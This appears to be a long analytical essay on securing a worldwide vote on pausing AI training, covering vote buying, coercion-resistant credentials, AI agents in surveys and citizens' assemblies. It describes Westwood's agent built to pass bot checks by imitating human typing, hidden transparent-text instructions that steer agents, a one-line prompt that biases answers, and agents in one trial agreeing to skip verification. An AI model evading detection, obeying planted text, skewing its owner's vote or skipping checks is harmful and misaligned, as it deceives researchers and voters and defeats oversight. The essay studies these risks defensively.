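Buying real votes is cheapest when the buyer knows who the opponents are. A buyer who can't identify them will pay many people who already support the pause. Because 48 in every 100 voters would have voted yes anyway, each voter bought at random shifts the margin by only 1.04 votes on average. An opinion poll by country or age group would help the buyer find likely opponents.

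Checking uniqueness would therefore make cheating tens of thousands of times more expensive, but cheating would still cost far less than the $1 billion that a company might gain from winning. The $30 price could be far too low or far too high. World has verified about 18 million people, so a buyer of 4 million credentials would need more than a fifth of them, which would push the price up. But Idena's operators kept going when an account earned as little as $2 per round. At $2 each, 3.85 million voters would cost less than $8 million.

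The main argument that vote buying on this scale would fail is that it couldn't stay secret. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) argues that a massive vote-buying operation inevitably becomes public, so the authorities can respond, even by returning to manual voting. That is plausible, since somebody among 4 million sellers would talk. But the authorities could know that buyers are active without knowing which votes to remove. Idena's developers knew about one pool in December 2020, and pools still grew for well over a year. The organisers of a worldwide vote would also have no manual system to return to, unless they had built one.

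### Ballots that leave no receipt

Vote buyers want proof before paying, but a voter who drops a paper ballot into a box leaves without any. Researchers call a voting system receipt-free if voters can't obtain proof of how they voted. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) describes a stronger property, coercion resistance, which means that voters can disobey instructions, including an instruction not to vote, without the coercer being able to tell.

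Many online systems create receipts because they let voters check that the count includes their vote. If Mira's phone keeps the random number it used to encrypt her ballot, she can give it to a buyer along with her secret. The buyer can then repeat the calculation and confirm that the ballot on the public list is hers and is a yes. A program on a blockchain could even pay her automatically. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that voters could also put their key in sealed hardware that will sign only what the buyer wants. Cryptographers have proposed a test showing that somebody has full use of a key, but the operators in Idena had full use of the keys, so they could have passed it.

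Removing receipts doesn't stop a coercer who can do without them. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes three such methods:

- **Forced abstention:** the coercer keeps the person from voting, for example by confiscating their credential.
- **Randomisation:** the coercer makes the person choose by a random method, such as tossing a coin.
- **Simulation:** the coercer takes the person's credential and votes in their place.

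If a coercer kept 4 million opponents of the pause from voting, the vote would be tied at 48 million. The coercer could check that they had obeyed if a public list showed which registered voters had taken part.

### Votes that can be changed

Another defence is to let people vote again and count only their last vote. Estonia, which has offered internet voting since 2005, does this. Someone whose employer watches them vote at noon can replace that vote in the evening. Qiao and colleagues cite research showing that about 98 percent of Estonia's online voters voted only once. Most of them presumably had no reason to vote again, so the figure doesn't show that the option is useless.

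Letting voters replace their ballots works badly against a coercer who lives with the voter. The coercer can keep the voter's phone, or wait until the last minutes and vote then. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) considers ballots that stay sealed until voting ends and that voters can replace before then. The coercer can still demand a particular ballot just before the deadline and see that no replacement follows. The design also opens each ballot under the voter's pseudonym, so a buyer who pays afterwards can check what each person chose. Decrypting only the total would prevent this.

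The Loki voting system was meant to solve the last-minute problem. A trusted server adds dummy ballots to each voter's public record to hide when the voter really voted. Each genuine ballot contains a secret list of the earlier ballots the voter cast freely. Under pressure, the voter gives the coercer a false list, and the server ignores ballots that use it.

Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer could often guess the real list. They used figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections, in which more than 95 percent of online voters voted once. The server would have had so few repeat votes to imitate that most records would have contained only one or two ballots, so a coercer would have had few lists to try. A coercer with time to cast three ballots would have succeeded at least 80 percent of the time.

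They also proved a more general result that matters for any remote vote. No system in a large class, which includes all the well-known designs, can stop last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. Without that secret, a coercer who has everything the voter has can do everything the voter can do, and the authorities can't tell them apart. The voter therefore has to receive the secret when and where the coercer can't watch.

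### Fake credentials to hand over

In 2005, Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed giving voters fake credentials as well as a real one. Both kinds appear to work, but the system silently discards votes cast with the fakes. A threatened voter can hand over a fake and later vote with the real one. The scheme would also ruin the market for votes, because a seller could make several fakes and sell each to a different buyer.

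Merino (2025), in *Votegral*, describes a complete voting system based on this idea. It includes TRIP, a procedure for handing out the credentials in person. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, explain it as follows:

1. An official checks who the voter is and gives them a ticket. The voter may not use a phone or any other device in the booth.
2. Inside the booth, the ticket unlocks a kiosk, which prints a code and a symbol. The voter picks an envelope with that symbol and scans the code on it, and the kiosk prints two more codes. This is the real credential.
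3. To make a fake one, the voter scans an envelope first, and the kiosk then prints all the codes at once. The voter can make as many as they like and marks each so that only they know which is real.
4. The voter shows any one of them to the official on the way out, and later activates the real one on a device they trust.

The order of the steps distinguishes a real credential from a fake one. For a real credential, the kiosk's first code commits it to an answer before it reads the random number on the envelope, so it can't forge the proof that the credential is real. It can forge that proof if it reads the number first. The finished papers look alike, so the voter, who knows the order, can't prove it to anyone else. But a voter who doesn't notice that the order is wrong could leave with only fake credentials while a dishonest kiosk keeps the real one.

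Merino, Azhir and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, who registered and voted in a mock election. Of the 120 who learned about fake credentials, 96 percent understood them and 53 percent said they would make some in real life. About a quarter of all participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced coercion or vote buying, most often by a family member. The sample was small, and some people who opposed online voting refused to take part. An earlier trial with 41 doctoral students, reported by Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2022) in *TRIP*, also had mixed results, with 42.5 percent of participants rating the system's usability B or better.

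The most worrying result is that 10 percent of those 120 people voted with a fake credential by mistake, minutes after receiving it. The study couldn't test whether people would remember years later which credential was real. If a tenth of the 100 million voters made this mistake, the system would discard 10 million honest votes. If 7 million of those came from opponents of the pause and 3 million from supporters, the count would be tied at 45 million each. The system couldn't warn these voters, because a warning would also tell a coercer that the credential was fake.

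### When the buyer holds the phone

Suppose an operator keeps Mira's phone from the day she registers until voting ends. She can't replace her vote, because the operator will vote last. If she registered remotely, the operator could have watched, so she has no secret of her own. If she registered at a booth, she could have hidden a slip of paper with her real credential and activated it on a friend's phone. For people who can't hide even the slip, Merino, Colombo and colleagues suggest that they assign their real vote to a political party or another proxy while in the booth, then leave with only fake credentials. These voters would have to trust the kiosk, and they could no longer choose how to vote on each question.

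None of this helps if Mira doesn't know or care that she has a vote, as many of Idena's puppets apparently didn't. She would have no reason to keep the real credential for herself.

A polling booth gives stronger protection than voting at home because officials force privacy on everyone, including people who would like to sell their votes. At home, a voter can invite the buyer in. A voter with a phone can still photograph the ballot in a booth, and the Boston participants thought this was the most likely form of vote buying. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* uses such cases, along with postal ballots, to argue that modern democracies no longer have perfect coercion resistance. But a buyer of photographs needs each voter to go to the polling station and take one, while an online buyer with 100,000 credentials can cast all the votes with a program.

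Ford proposed a way to use supervised booths in a worldwide vote in *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (2026). People who attend a pseudonym party would get a short-term ticket to a nearby booth, where they would make real and fake credentials. They could then vote online for years. At five minutes per person, a site with 1,000 people would need ten booths for more than eight hours, and 100 million voters would need a million booths.

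Somebody would have to supervise the voting booths. A government that wanted a particular result might run the booths in its own country, and it could put a camera in each one.

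## AI agents among the voters

Idena's operators paid people to pass its tests because software couldn't. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision, can now do much of what those people did. Some agents pose as voters who don't exist. Others act for real people who want help, and organisers may find it both impossible and unfair to exclude these agents.

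### Counting agents

A person can't be copied, but an operator can copy an AI agent by starting the program again, and can give each copy its own account. A thousand copies may use the same model and follow the same instruction, while a single agent may consist of several models that check one another's work. Organisers who wanted to give each agent one vote would have to decide whether to count programs, models or operators.

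Xia and colleagues, who surveyed research on AI agents and blockchains, found no standard that lets anyone count AI voters as distinct. They define unique identity by a simple condition. For any two agents a and b,

if a ≠ b, then id(a) ≠ id(b)

A rule that no two AI agents may share an identifier does not protect a vote from one actor with many identifiers. An operator with 4 million copies of an agent could comply by giving each copy its own.

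They suggest that a better definition might use a model's fingerprint (a technical signature that identifies it), a statement by the operator, or a deposit. With fingerprints, all copies of a popular model would share one vote, even if a million people ran them. Deposits would give more votes to whoever could pay for more agents, much like token-weighted voting. Operators' statements would mean counting people and companies again, and somebody would have to check the statements.

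Another idea is to cap AI voters' total weight at some fraction of all votes, say 10 percent. Xia and colleagues know of no DAO that does this. To enforce a cap, organisers would have to identify which accounts belonged to agents, and an operator who wanted to exceed it would claim that its agents were people.

### Agents that answer surveys

Online surveys offer the best evidence on whether anyone would notice AI agents voting. Survey companies pay people small sums to answer questions and have spent years trying to keep bots out. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an agent he had built to get past their defences.

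Westwood's program read each page of a survey and passed the questions to o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It also gave the model an invented person's age, race, education, income and home state, and a record of that person's earlier answers. The program then imitated someone at a keyboard, pausing as if to read and typing one letter at a time, with mistakes. Westwood gave it a general prompt of about 500 words and no help with particular questions.

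He ran it 300 times, with a new invented person each time, on 20 questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7 percent of the tasks that are too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, which would have given it away if it had completed them.

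A few fake answers could change the result of a close poll. Westwood took seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led. He didn't insert any, and an attacker would also have needed accounts that the pollsters happened to select.

Researchers disagree about how many agents already answer surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) questioned the evidence that contamination was "real and substantial". The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply, and one of them works for the survey company Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* described a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detection tool. The tool flagged text as probably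 machine-written in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

A more independent study came in October 2026, when Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, several AI agents, and paid respondents on seven platforms (*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*). Some tests were useless because agents passed them or many humans failed them. The researchers kept the five best and counted how many respondents failed at least one.

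| Who answered | Share failing |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific, the best platform | 6.0% |
| MTurk, the worst platform | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| ChatGPT's Atlas agent with a human helping | 66.7% |
| Agents whose designers had not seen the survey | 100% |
| Agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% |

The platform figures aren't exact counts of agents, because people who paste in answers can fail the tests and a good enough agent can pass them. (The designer of the last agent didn't try to evade one of the five tests, Google's reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken web browsers' terms and conditions.) But the results suggest that Westwood's agent succeeded partly because the tests he used were poor. Zhang and colleagues did better by looking for things machines do differently, such as typing at an unnaturally even pace or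 obeying instructions in transparent text that people can't see.

The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that paid $1, compared with 8.2 minutes for a human, and cost $6.23 to run. It would lose money on surveys, but a vote is worth much more. In the example vote, 4 million runs at that price would cost about $25 million, which a company that valued winning at $1 billion could easily afford. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, add that the cost of agents is falling fast and that operators learn from every published test what to hide.

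They also propose watching for answers that become too similar, because agents deployed in large numbers are nearly identical. This might help in a consultation like Landemore's, where people would talk freely to a chatbot, but it wouldn't help with a yes-or-no ballot, where millions of honest voters give the same answer. Analyzing typing patterns, the most effective test Zhang and colleagues found, would also fail on such a ballot, since a voter who ticks one box types almost nothing.

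### Comments that nobody wrote

Open consultations are easier targets than paid panels because anyone with the link can take part. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey from September 2025 whose organisers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

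Governments face the same problem. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal government's website, where they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments received, and later withdrew them. Each was worded differently, unlike many of the false comments on net neutrality in 2017. When Weiss asked people to pick out the machine-written comments, they did no better than chance.

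In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas appliances through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. The board rejected the rules. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written the comments. That doesn't show that most of the comments were false. People may honestly use AI to write to a regulator, just as they have long signed form letters, so detecting machine-written text doesn't settle whether a real person endorsed it.

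### Puzzles only a human can solve

Organisers can use tools such as reCAPTCHA to block known AI services, but according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, an agent that runs on someone's own computer can often get past these tools by briefly handing control to a human.

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose checking for a human repeatedly, not just at registration. In every time window, each account would have to answer a new challenge within seconds, and nobody could reuse the answer for another account. If an attacker has m helpers, and each can solve at most τ challenges per window, the number of accounts s that the attacker can keep active is limited by

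s ≤ m × τ

The proof assumes that AI systems nearly always fail the challenges. The evidence comes from a trial in which 30 people aged 18 to 45 each attempted 80 challenges. People matched distorted images correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for AI models, and solved short reasoning tasks 85 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent. People scored 100 percent at reading a phrase aloud and 95 percent at following moving targets, while the models scored about zero on both.

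These results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Maleki and colleagues, who call the results "illustrative rather than definitive", don't name the models. They used them through standard interfaces without adapting them to the tasks, and slow responses caused many of the failures. The human participants also failed 15 percent of the reasoning tasks, and because they were young, the results make the challenges look easier than a worldwide electorate would find them.

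A correct answer to a puzzle that no machine could solve would only show that some human had solved it. At 12 seconds each, 4 million puzzles would take hired workers about 13,300 hours and cost the attacker less than $27,000 in wages at $2 an hour. The organisers could make everyone answer in the same ten minutes, so that one worker could handle only 50 accounts. The attacker would then need 80,000 workers at once, which is a serious obstacle, but honest voters would also have to turn up in those ten minutes.

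### Agents with a verified owner

*Who Answered This Survey?* distinguishes someone who invents hundreds of respondents from a real respondent who lets an agent fill in the survey. A check on the data might catch the real respondent's use of an agent but miss the invented people. A vote that required proof of personhood would exclude the invented people but let the real person's agent vote.

In March 2026 World released AgentKit, a set of tools that lets people link AI agents to their World ID. When a linked agent visits a website, the site can check that it is linked to a verified human without learning who that person is. If one person runs a hundred agents, the site can recognise that they share an owner and apply one limit to all of them.

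An election could work in the same way. If Mira, the voter in the earlier example, gave her voting credential to an agent, the agent would produce the same nullifier as her phone, so the system would accept only one ballot from the two. The organisers wouldn't need to define an agent, because they would count Mira once, however many programs she used. But the link shows only that she authorised the agent, not that she chose how it voted.

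Mira would also want to limit the agent to one ballot in one election. Crypto wallets already offer keys with similar restrictions, but they are hard to build correctly. Xia and colleagues describe an audit in which the security company Quantstamp found that keys with a spending limit could be used to empty an account, and that a programming error gave every key the same permissions. They also cite a trial in which AI agents that were supposed to verify each other's credentials sometimes agreed to skip the check.

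### What delegation could add

Supporters of personal voting agents argue that voters have too little attention to spare, which helps explain why so few token holders vote in DAOs. A conscientious voter on limits to AI training would have to read technical evaluations, the companies' replies and forecasts of what a pause would cost. An agent could read all of it, in any language, and work out how it bears on what its owner cares about. Without an agent, most people would realistically give the question a few minutes' thought or not vote at all.

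In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, proposed that DAO participants use personal AI models to vote for them. The model would infer its owner's preferences from their writing, conversations and what they told it directly, and would ask them about important questions when it was unsure.

Delegation can also make a group's judgment worse. Suppose 101 voters each have a 60 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all follow one adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, each voter is right more often, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time.

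Xia and colleagues summarise research on liquid democracy, in which people can pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. Kahng and colleagues proved that when people choose whom to delegate to using only what they know about those around them, no method of delegating can both improve on direct voting in some cases and reliably avoid harm in others. Berinsky and colleagues found that serious harm was unlikely under more realistic assumptions. But in two experiments by Campbell and colleagues, people delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than they would have if everyone had voted.

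These studies concern delegation to other people. A popular AI model could have far more followers than any human adviser, which makes shared mistakes more dangerous. An agent that explained the question but left the vote to its owner would provide much of the same information and preserve more independent judgments, though it would save less time.

### An agent that follows instructions

Suppose Mira tells her agent to vote for the pause unless the set scale would also stop university research. The agent reads the proposal, finds that it wouldn't, and votes yes. This is close to proxy voting, which some countries already allow. Britain, for example, allows it but limits how many people one proxy can act for.

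The agent might misunderstand her condition, or somebody might mislead it. To catch agents, Zhang and colleagues used transparent text that told them to give a particular unlikely answer, and many obeyed. A campaign could hide similar instructions on a web page agents are likely to read before voting. The agent could guard against both problems by showing Mira the completed ballot and waiting for her to approve it, which would take a few seconds.

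### An agent that predicts its owner's opinion

Now suppose Mira has never thought about the pause, and her agent votes as it expects she would. If everyone did this, the result might still be right. Say the agents misjudge one owner in ten, equally often in both directions. Of the 48 million supporters of the pause, 4.8 million would have their votes cast as no, and of the 52 million opponents, 5.2 million would have theirs cast as yes:

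48 million − 4.8 million + 5.2 million = 48.4 million yes

The pause would still fail, by 48.4 million to 51.6 million, but 10 million people would have voted against their own wishes, and most would never know.

The errors might not be so evenly spread. When Westwood's agent played invented people, it exaggerated the link between age and home ownership. Of those over 65, 94.3 percent owned their homes, and none of those under 30 did. Whoever it was playing, it also never agreed with two statements on a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. People with unusual or unpopular opinions would be the most likely to have an agent that votes as a more typical person would. A model that knew more about them would do better, but it would need access to their messages, and a file that predicts someone's politics is useful to a hostile government.

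In the largest trial covered by Xia and colleagues' survey, Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agents' choices mostly matched the actual outcomes. Matching outcomes is easier than representing a person, because an agent can do it by always siding with the majority. None of the AI governance systems in the survey had voted in a working DAO with anything at stake.

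Better prediction wouldn't help if Mira has no opinion, because the agent then has nothing to predict and must guess what she would think after hearing the arguments. Her answer might depend on who presented them and in what order. The agent would be choosing the presenter and the order for her, and the resulting vote would be counted as hers.

### One company's model in millions of hands

Suppose opinion has shifted, so that 52 million voters want the pause and 48 million don't. Of these 100 million voters, 40 million vote through agents built on the same company's model, and that company trains models above the set scale. Those 40 million are divided in the same proportion as everyone else.

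If the agents misjudge one owner in 20, at the same rate among yes and no supporters, they will cast 2 million wrong votes. Most of these cancel out, and the pause's lead shrinks only from 4 million to 3.84 million. But if all 2 million errors turn a yes into a no, the vote is tied at 50 million each and training continues, even though every voter is a real person who voted once and chose their agent freely.

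This could happen without the company intending it. Everyone would be using copies of the same model, so any tendency to favour its maker's side of an argument would be present in all of them. It would also be easy to do on purpose. When Westwood added one sentence to his agent's prompt telling it never to answer in a way that was negative towards China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3 to 11.7 percent. In another test he told the agent to favour one political party, and it did so while still reporting the party affiliation of the person it was playing. A company that needed to change only one vote in 20 could be much subtler.

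Organisers could limit the damage by capping the agents' share of the vote. With a cap of 20 percent, the 40 million delegated ballots would count as 15 million alongside the 60 million cast directly, so each delegated ballot would be worth 0.375 of a vote. The cap would penalise people who delegate because they are disabled or can't read the ballot's language, and it would encourage others who delegate to hide their use of an agent.

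Organisers of a vote could bar an AI model from voting on rules for the company that made it. That company's competitors might have an interest in the result too, so voters might have to use a model from a company or public body that didn't train large systems. Independent testers could also have each model vote for thousands of invented owners whose wishes they knew, and check whether its mistakes favoured one side. They would have to test the version that voters used, which the company could change the next day unless people ran the model on their own devices.

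Requiring each owner to approve their agent's ballot would be simpler and would work with any model, but it would catch a switched vote only if the owner had an opinion to compare it with.

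## Random samples in place of a mass vote

Fake accounts, rented identities and AI agents all threaten a vote that anyone can join. For a random sample, the organisers take a list of people, pick names by lottery and invite only those people. An actor who opens 4 million accounts gains nothing, because the organisers don't invite those accounts. To change the result, the actor has to get false names onto the list or win over people the lottery has picked.

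Organisers use lotteries for opinion polls, which ask for an immediate answer, and for citizens' assemblies, whose members hear evidence and debate it first.

### How accurate a small sample is

Suppose a share p of the population holds some view and the organisers ask n people at random. In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the share holding that view will differ from p by no more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

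For a random sample of 1,000 people from an evenly divided population, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 1,000 represents the whole world about as precisely as it would represent Norway.

In the example vote, 48 percent want a pause. In most samples of 1,000 voters, support would fall between 45 and 51 percent, and about one sample in ten would wrongly show a majority for a pause. To cut the margin of error to half a percentage point, the organisers would need to sample about 38,000 people, or one voter in 2,600.

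A large group of volunteers can be less accurate than a much smaller sample. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about 10 million mock ballots, got more than 2 million back and forecast an easy win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. George Gallup had correctly forecast Roosevelt's win from a sample of about 50,000.

Small differences in enthusiasm can cause such an error. Suppose the organisers open a consultation to the same 100 million people, and 1.06 percent of the pause's supporters join but only 0.94 percent of its opponents. The million participants will favour a pause by 51 percent to 49, overstating its support by 3 points. A result from ten million volunteers would be no more accurate if supporters were still that much more likely to join. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng estimated in 2018 that answers from about 2.3 million Americans on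 the 2016 presidential election were no more accurate than those from a random sample of about 400.

### Where fake identities come back

A random sample will contain about the same share of false names as the list it is drawn from. If 4 million of the 104 million names on the list are false, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 38 of them, the same 3.8 percent as in the mass vote.

Refusals can greatly increase the share of false names. Suppose only one real person in 20 accepts the invitation, but the attacker accepts on behalf of every false name. Of 20,000 invitations, about 769 go to false names and 19,231 to real people, of whom 962 accept. False names then make up 44 percent of the acceptances. The organisers can guard against false names far more easily than in a mass vote, because they have only 1,731 acceptances to check and can require participants to turn up in person.

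Many organisers save money by drawing their samples from commercial survey panels. Such a sample is random only among volunteers, some of whom may have joined under several names or be using AI agents like those Westwood built.

Real people who refuse to take part also distort a sample. Climate Assembly UK sent out 30,000 invitations in 2019, and about 1,750 people volunteered. The organisers picked 110 of them to match the population on traits such as age, education and concern about climate change. Such matching corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. In 2018, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared more than 4,000 American election polls with the election results and found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what sampling alone would produce.

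Recruiters can cheat too. In February 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly disclosed that someone working for its polling company had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of the agreed method. All seven were real people, so checking that each member was a unique person would not have caught the problem.

No complete list of the world's people exists, so the organisers of a 2021 global assembly on climate change picked 100 points on a map by lottery, weighted by population. Local groups near each point found several candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population. An attacker has no register to fill with false names but could try to corrupt the local groups.

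### What polls on AI leave open

Question wording still affects a poll's results when the sampling is better. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and the pollsters' methods probably differed as well. The 22-point gap is about seven times the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 people.

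Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals. A person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down hasn't said which models should stop or what benefits they would give up. A citizens' assembly gives people time to work out their answers to these questions.

### What AI companies asked, and what they did next

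OpenAI's grants of 2023 were one of several attempts by AI companies and non-profits to consult a limited group of people.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | At least 500 sought for each of ten teams | How chatbots should behave | A new team at OpenAI |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model | A test model, and one principle in a released model |
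| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, in several countries | Transparency, cultural sensitivity and data retention | Published results |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 per round, in about 70 countries | Hopes, fears and trust | Public data |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | More than 1,000, in several countries | OpenAI's rules for its models | Some changes to the rules |
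| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | How people use AI and what they want from it | Published findings |

Anthropic's work with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went furthest towards building a working model from public opinion. A survey company recruited adults to reflect the US population by age, gender, income and region. The participants wrote 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast about 38,000 votes on one another's. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, then rewrote the popular ones as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own list of principles.

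They trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it included a principle from this work on respect for disability rights. But Claude's users had no part in the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which, according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote with help from the model and some outside experts.

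OpenAI's later exercise had a more direct effect. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and declined others. It refused, for instance, to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of mass targeting. The refusal may well have been wise, but OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the questions and decided which answers to follow.

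Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which polls a sample of people, lets them discuss the subject in small groups with access to experts, and polls them again. In the 2023 forum, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. Most accepted chatbots that remember a user's past conversations, as long as people know about it. Landemore has described Meta's participants as randomly selected, which makes these forums closer to a lottery than most of the other exercises. But it's hard to trace any particular rule for Meta's chatbots to the forums, and Landemore now calls them one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

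The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues repeat a survey at intervals, so they can show whether opinion is changing. They survey people who have signed up to an online panel, so they leave out most people who are offline. The project doesn't build large AI models, so it can only offer its findings to companies and governments that do.

The participants in Anthropic's interviews, which ran in 70 languages, were Claude users who chose to spend time talking to an AI interviewer about AI, not a random sample. People who avoid AI, or who had lost work because of it, were unlikely to take part. For 81,000 participants, the formula for sampling error would give a margin of about a third of a percentage point, but it applies only to random samples.

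Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, criticised such exercises in a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She objected that the companies set the agenda and don't have to follow the results, and that some exercises had screened out people who knew little about AI. Screening produces better-informed answers, but it excludes people whom the companies' decisions will affect. She asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is supposed to govern can ever provide real oversight. So far, the companies have used public input to adjust how a chatbot talks, and none has asked a random sample whether to train the next model.

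### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertisements

Taiwan's government went further in 2024, when online advertisements were using AI to impersonate celebrities and cheat people out of their money. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has described the process in several talks. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about the problem. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose a group of 447 that matched the population.

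According to Tang, the assembly's members met online at tables of ten. An AI system showed transcripts, wrote summaries, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. Each table could forward only proposals that all its members could live with. Another AI model, developed in Taiwan, combined these proposals into one package. Eighty-five percent of the assembly supported the package, and the rest said they could live with it.

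Several parties then backed legislation, and Tang, the project's most prominent advocate, says that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Nobody can tell whether the legislature would have acted without the assembly. Even so, elected politicians with the power to enforce the assembly's recommendations took them up, which did not happen with any of the company exercises.

Selecting participants by text message gave someone with two phones twice the chance of an invitation, and the volunteers may have been angrier about scams than most people. But it would have been hard to flood the process with fake participants. Taiwan has roughly 30 million mobile subscriptions, so a scammer with 10,000 SIM cards could expect to receive only about 67 of the 200,000 messages.

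The rule that everyone at a table must be able to live with a proposal worked well when the topic was a crime that nearly everybody opposes. It would be much harder to satisfy for a pause in AI training. If a fifth of the population couldn't live with a pause, only about one in nine tables of ten people would have nobody who would block it. Tang presents it as an advantage that drastic proposals never get past the table. A supporter of a pause could reply that such a rule protects companies already training large models.

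### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposes a global assembly on AI alongside local ones, and points to four European panels of 200 randomly selected citizens each. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) applies the idea to the narrower question of how fast companies should develop the most powerful models.

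Landemore and Tang wrote after a month of unusual agreement. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement of AI models. He also promised independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems, and Altman made the same promise. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies still can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears that a rival will continue, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other.

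Many people describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but a hunter who leaves to catch a hare gets a small, certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only out of fear that another will leave first.

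Some invented numbers show what depends on trust. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. If a company believes that its only rival will slow down with probability p, it should slow down too when

10 × p > 6

or when p is above 60 percent. With four rivals who decide independently, all four must keep to the agreement, so the condition becomes 10 × p⁴ > 6. The company then needs to be about 88 percent sure of each of them.

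Evidence that rivals are keeping their word can therefore change what a company does, without a world authority to force it. Landemore and Tang think this requires inspections and a witness all parties believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could inspect, but the companies would engage them and set the thresholds they judge against. Competitors therefore have little reason to trust their reports, and rival governments have even less. Governments can't be the witness because they are also in the race. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

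The argument works only if everyone prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. If racing while the others slow down is worth 12, a company will race even if it is certain they will keep their word, and no witness can change that. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the assembly would have to change what leaders want as well as what they know. Trump may have been speaking for effect, though, and governments have changed their minds about weapons they once raced to build.

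Ordinary citizens also can't tell whether a company has secretly trained a larger model, so they would rely on evaluators for that. The assembly could choose the limits, appoint or approve the evaluators, and judge whether they had acted properly, which is the kind of work Xiyue thought suited to citizens. A rival would find it easier to believe an evaluator who answered to the assembly than one the developer had hired.

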